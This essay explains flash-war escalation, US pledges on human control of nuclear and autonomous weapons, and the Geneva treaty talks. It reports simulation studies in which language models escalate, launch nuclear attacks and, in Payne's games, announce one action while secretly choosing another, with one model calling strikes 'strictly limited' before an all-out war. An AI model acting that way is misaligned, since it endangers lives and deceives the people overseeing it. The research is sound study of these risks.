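A flash war is a hypothetical conflict that escalates through interacting automated systems before people can stop it. Two harmless pricing programs show the mechanism. In 2011 one bookseller's program always charged 1.27059 times a competitor's price for a textbook on fly genetics, while the competitor's charged 0.9983 times the first one's price. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* reports that the price on Amazon passed $23.6 million. Each full round multiplied it by

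*1.27059 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.27,*

so a book that started at $50 would have needed about 55 rounds. Either rule would have been harmless against a competitor with a fixed price.

The article fears that cyber defences which strike back automatically could behave in the same way. Suppose that countries A and B each have a program that disables two of the attacker's computers for every one affected, so that attacking never pays. If an attack affects more than 100 computers, the program may also strike military networks. Each reply takes two seconds:

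| Seconds | Country | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A spying program enters 10 of B's computers |
| 2 | B | Disables 20 of A's |
| 4 | A | Disables 40 of B's |
| 6 | B | Disables 80 of A's |
| 8 | A | Disables 160 of B's, passing B's limit |
| 10 | B | Disables 320 of A's, including some that run air defence radar |

A's officers have lost their radar and may reasonably conclude that bombers are coming. Nobody on either side chose this outcome. An officer who needs a minute to understand the first reply will finish 52 seconds after the last one, too late to prevent it.

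The exchange grows because the product of the two multipliers, 2 × 2 = 4, is greater than 1. If A's program disabled only 0.4 computers for each one it lost, the product would be 0.8 and the exchange would die away. So one country can stop the escalation by itself, but it has to accept more damage than it inflicts. As the Defense One article points out, the country that stops first is also exposed to further attack. Its officers may therefore hesitate even if they understand what is happening.

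The hypothesis is most plausible for computer networks and for weapons already within range of each other. Troops and ships usually take hours or days to move, which gives people time to talk, but they may not use that time if a machine presents its proposals as urgent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes a hypothetical system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several responses. With only minutes to react, commanders might rely entirely on the system. A human in the loop would then delay the escalation without preventing it.

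### Why a battlefield has no circuit breaker

The same article proposes a remedy modelled on the trading halts that followed the crash of May 2010. A treaty would define a measure of escalation, based for instance on the number of combatants, fronts and kinds of weapon. If this measure rose too fast, all AI weapons and decision-support systems would pause or reduce their attacks. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

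A stock exchange can do this because every trade passes through its computers, but no institution sees what both armies are doing or can switch off their weapons. Neither side could easily check that the other had installed the breaker, and a winning country would be tempted to disable its own. An attacker might also seize territory and then benefit from the pause. According to the article, a short-term defeat is better than a wider war, but a country about to lose its capital would probably disagree.

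Exchanges can also cancel trades. In the cyber example, staff could restart many of the computers, but if A's officers had fired at an airliner they took for a bomber, nobody could have reversed the deaths.

A country can still put a circuit breaker on its own systems without a treaty. If B's program had needed a person's approval after two replies, it would have stopped before the strike on A's radar. B would have been more exposed for the minute or so that approval took. That risk may be acceptable when the attack is on office computers, but less so when missiles are in the air.

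### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers cannot observe how AI systems behave in a nuclear crisis, so they use simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a language model each lead an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy could send messages and choose up to three other actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, ran each of three starting scenarios ten times per model, and did not tell the models that the events were simulated.

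They gave each action a score, from −2 for conciliatory acts to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none reduced tension significantly over the 14 days. In the scenario that began without a conflict, their use of nuclear weapons differed widely:

| Model | Nuclear attacks as a share of all actions | Average number per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0 |
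| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 20.4 |

Even at a rate of 0.21 per cent, GPT-3.5 launched more than one nuclear attack per simulated fortnight. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Nobody would deploy that version as it is, but users can sometimes undo a model's safety training.

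The results depend heavily on how people set up the model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they lowered its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01, the average escalation score fell by 48 per cent. In a separate test, they asked the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting. The score fell by 57 per cent, and nuclear attacks, already rare, disappeared.

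Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment does show that escalation is not a fixed trait, since an instruction of fewer than 50 words made the model much calmer. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. Commanders who thought caution was losing them a war might remove the instruction, and a different short instruction might make a model more aggressive.

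Payne tested newer models in a contest between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

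At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The players never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. It was restrained in the four games without one and lost them all to the other models. In the eight games with a deadline, it won six and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of all six wins falling in those eight games would be about 3%. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

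Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose an option so near the top of the scale that an accident generated by the program raised it to the maximum. In one of these, the model had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited".

### From simulated choices to real advice

These simulations may poorly predict what a model would advise an officer in a real crisis. A model playing a leader in a game may treat nuclear weapons as game pieces, particularly if its instructions encourage risk. Payne told some players to imitate aggressive leaders, and told some that their opportunity might not come again. He also scored the games by who won, with no separate penalty for millions of deaths.

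Neither Rivera and colleagues nor Payne had people play the same games for comparison. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar exercises tend to be more cautious. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That study is better evidence of a difference between models and people, though the experts also knew that nobody would die.

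Restraint in real crises is also hard to measure. No country has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, but Payne notes luck may explain some of that record. A more aggressive adviser would not cause a war by itself, since a president could ignore it, but it could still do harm by leaving calmer options off a short list.

Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs [large language models] should make nuclear decisions". His results are more useful as a warning about testing. A model that shows restraint when it has plenty of time may act differently under a deadline, and launch on warning always involves a deadline. Anyone who wants to use a model in nuclear planning should test it under that pressure, with several phrasings of the same question and with officers deciding whether to follow its advice.

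### Pledges to keep people in control

The United States has said repeatedly that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but the statements do not all cover the same ground:

- **Nuclear Posture Review, 2022:** the government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.
- **Defence act for the 2025 financial year:** Congress stated that the use of AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a launch order requires "positive human actions".
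- **Statement of February 2026:** a senior defence official told The Washington Post that a human remained in the loop on all decisions "on whether to employ nuclear weapons", according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. The official added that no policy under consideration would give the decision to AI.

The 2022 promise is the broadest because it covers the information that reaches the president. Under the 2026 wording, software alone could judge whether an attack was under way, as long as a person then decided how to respond. The official may not have meant to narrow the policy, but a false warning does its damage during that judgement. The defence act's statement is also a declaration of policy, and it uses the word "should".

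The Biden administration tried to talk with other nuclear powers about the need for a human in the loop. A promise to keep one there would be as hard to verify as any other limit on military software, but it might make governments less likely to automate a launch merely because they expected their rivals to.

None of these statements gives the president more time, though Congress called for a study of ways to do so in the 2019 defence act, as *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, explains. When General Anthony Cotton headed Strategic Command, he said it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. In Blair's schedule, software that let the president start deliberating at minute 5 instead of minute 10 would extend the seven minutes to twelve. But the radars would not confirm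 the attack any sooner, because the missiles would still have to come into view. For the extra five minutes, the president would have only satellite evidence, as Petrov did at first.

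## Rules on human control of weapons

The pledges to keep a human in the loop cover only nuclear weapons. For other weapons, Pentagon policy requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while campaigners for a treaty want "meaningful human control". Neither phrase sets a minimum time for a person to decide, and armies can interpret both in ways that leave an operator unable to stop a mistaken attack.

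### What the two standards require

The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced in 2023. The newer version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise this judgment. The Arms Control Association noted that the new version again left "appropriate levels" unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) also criticised the ambiguity. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's gun with two seconds to stop a missile needs different rules from a bomb meant for a house. But the undefined wording leaves the Pentagon to judge what is appropriate for its own weapons.

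"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without such control. The nearest thing to a set of clauses is a draft by government experts who met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the group's initials, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That is almost as elastic as the American phrase, but the draft lists measures that states should take:

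| | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The weapon finishes its attack within the period and area the commander intended, or else stops or asks for instructions | States limit the weapon's operating time, area, types of target and number of attacks |
| Information | Trained operators can easily understand the controls and see the system's status | People can anticipate the weapon's effects, and a person assesses whether they are lawful |
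| Power to refuse | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions off | People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable or destroy itself |

A drone with a self-destruct timer but no off switch would meet the draft's last requirement, even though nobody could call off an attack. The directive requires a way to switch functions off, but it doesn't require that operators have enough time to use it. Neither the draft nor the directive protects an operator who refuses to let an attack go ahead.

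The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. It exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they select objects and not people as targets. A Patriot battery used for missile defense would probably be exempt, even though Patriots in that role shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

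### Twelve drones and a lorry

Suppose an army sends 12 drones to find and destroy rocket launchers in a farming district. They may search 100 square kilometres for two hours, and one operator supervises them all. When a drone finds a launcher, it shows him a picture and attacks 15 seconds later unless he cancels. One drone mistakes a lorry carrying irrigation pipes for a launcher. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice the alert, 12 to study the picture, 3 to decide and 2 to press the button:

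*5 + 12 + 3 + 2 = 22 seconds.*

The drone attacks the lorry seven seconds before he can stop it.

The Pentagon could approve these drones under the directive, because the display is clear, the cancel button works and the drones stay within the commander's limits. The directive's wording would allow reviewers to decide either that the commander had exercised appropriate judgment before launching them or that 15 seconds was too short.

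The Geneva draft would make approval harder. The drones have limits on time, area and type of target, but the commander also has to anticipate their effects, which is difficult in a farming district, where lorries are common. The draft might allow the same drones, with the same 15 seconds, in an empty desert.

Meaningful human control, read strictly, would require that the operator have enough time to examine the picture and stop the attack. A 30-second delay would be enough for one alert. If two alerts arrived together, he would finish with the second after 39 seconds, nine seconds too late. The army could add operators or make the drones wait for approval. Waiting would put the operator in the loop, but some real launchers would drive away in the meantime.

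The operator would also need to be free to cancel attacks. Suppose he cancels five in an afternoon, four of the targets turn out to have been real launchers, and his commander replaces him. The commander may have good reason, but the next operator will probably cancel fewer attacks and let through some that he should have stopped. An army could reduce the pressure to let attacks proceed by judging operators' decisions on what they could see at the time.

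### Software that only recommends targets

Both texts apply to weapons, so they don't cover programs that choose targets for people to approve. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The Geneva draft covers only systems that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Programs like Lavender and Maven fall outside both. An army could obey every clause about autonomous weapons and still give its officers 20 seconds to approve each name on a computer's list.

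The directive has other gaps. It excludes autonomous cyber weapons, such as the agents the US Army wants for attacking enemy networks. It also does not apply to the CIA or law enforcement, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*.

In September 2026, the experts in Geneva closed one loophole in the definition of autonomous weapons. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, their chairman explained that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. An army therefore cannot avoid it by adding an approval button to a weapon that can also attack by itself. He also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have picked out and a whole class of targets, such as any tank in an area. A weapon that chooses for itself within a class still counts as autonomous. These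 points do not extend the definition to software with no weapon attached.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the American definitions and describes disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Extending such definitions to decision-support systems would be difficult, because a rule covering every program that influences the choice of a target would also cover digital maps and spreadsheets.

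Regulating the decision to attack would be more practical. Rules could require a named person to examine evidence that did not come from the program that recommended the strike before a planned attack goes ahead. They could also require the army to record how long each review took and how many targets reviewers rejected. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians, whatever software an army uses, but it does not require these records.

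### Who can remove the human

The directive is Pentagon policy, and a deputy defence secretary approved the 2023 version, so the department can replace it without a new law. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The 2023 wording may therefore change.

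The Pentagon's targeting doctrine had already changed in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text says humans initiate actions in present systems, but envisages future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The reply and the doctrine can both be true, because the reply is about current practice and the change is envisaged for future systems. How much control humans keep also depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers critical.

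Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A separate command could build the expertise that Patriot crews lacked in 2003, but it would also have an interest in finding uses for autonomous weapons.

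Suppliers have some influence over this choice because they can try to make human approval a condition of their contracts, but the Pentagon can buy from another company. It has already barred Anthropic, whose language model was part of Maven, from military work.

### The Geneva talks

A treaty would give countries rules that no single government could rewrite. The experts in Geneva spent 30 days on the subject between 2024 and 2026, and adopted a report by consensus in September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that obeying the law requires human control and judgment, but called the report "significantly watered down". Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes. The final version no longer mentioned ethics, the design and development of weapons, or the need for weapons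 to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

The American position is puzzling because the country's own Directive 3000.09 calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Human Rights Watch does not say which state objected to which word, so the United States may not have objected to "explainable". It may also be willing to accept a duty in a policy it can rewrite, but not in a treaty.

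Some disputes were over very small changes. In a statement delivered that week, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked delegates to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Without that word, a state could argue that control by another machine was enough. Human Rights Watch also supported a clause allowing only a person to change a weapon's targets or mission.

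The convention's members met again in November for a review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

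Early on 21 November the conference settled for two more years of work. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. According to A News, the experts may also recommend the accord's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Their previous task, according to the United Nations (2025), was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

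Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one. It pointed out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. That support was wide, but it could not override the convention's consensus rule. The new mandate is a step forward from listing elements, but every opponent will still have a veto in 2028.

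### For and against a treaty

Austria argued at a preparatory meeting in September that countries need common rules to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The UN human rights office fears that autonomous weapons that target people will reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports. A treaty might also ease each country's fear that its rivals will remove human approval first.

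Russia said at the same meeting that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. That may be true of those that are more accurate than the weapons they replace, but a treaty could allow those. Existing law forbids the operator's army to attack the lorry deliberately, but it does not settle whether 15 seconds is enough time to recognise it.

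Verification is a more serious difficulty, because a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that attacks after 15 seconds. Access to the software would help, although a later update could change how the weapon behaves. But Turkey stated for the record in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. The draft of December 2025 didn't provide for outside inspection either. States would review their own weapons, exchange information voluntarily and investigate their own incidents. Other countries may learn little from such investigations. The United States, for example, has not published its inquiry into the Minab strike.

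A treaty can still discourage cheating without detecting every case. In the earlier two-player game, a country gained five points by removing human approval. Suppose that the same country would lose 20 points in trade and help from allies if others caught it breaking a treaty. Then cheating stops paying when

*chance of being caught > 5 ÷ 20 = 25 per cent.*

Compliance with a rule about a software setting could be hard to verify. Weapons could keep sealed records of each alert and approval for inspectors to open after a disputed attack, but the attacker would have to hand them over. Captured weapons are harder to hide than records. If a captured drone has no radio receiver, nobody could have called it back after launch, so a ban on such drones would be easier to enforce than a rule about how long an operator must look at a picture. The ban would not cover the drone that killed the lorry driver,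 because its operator had a working link to it.
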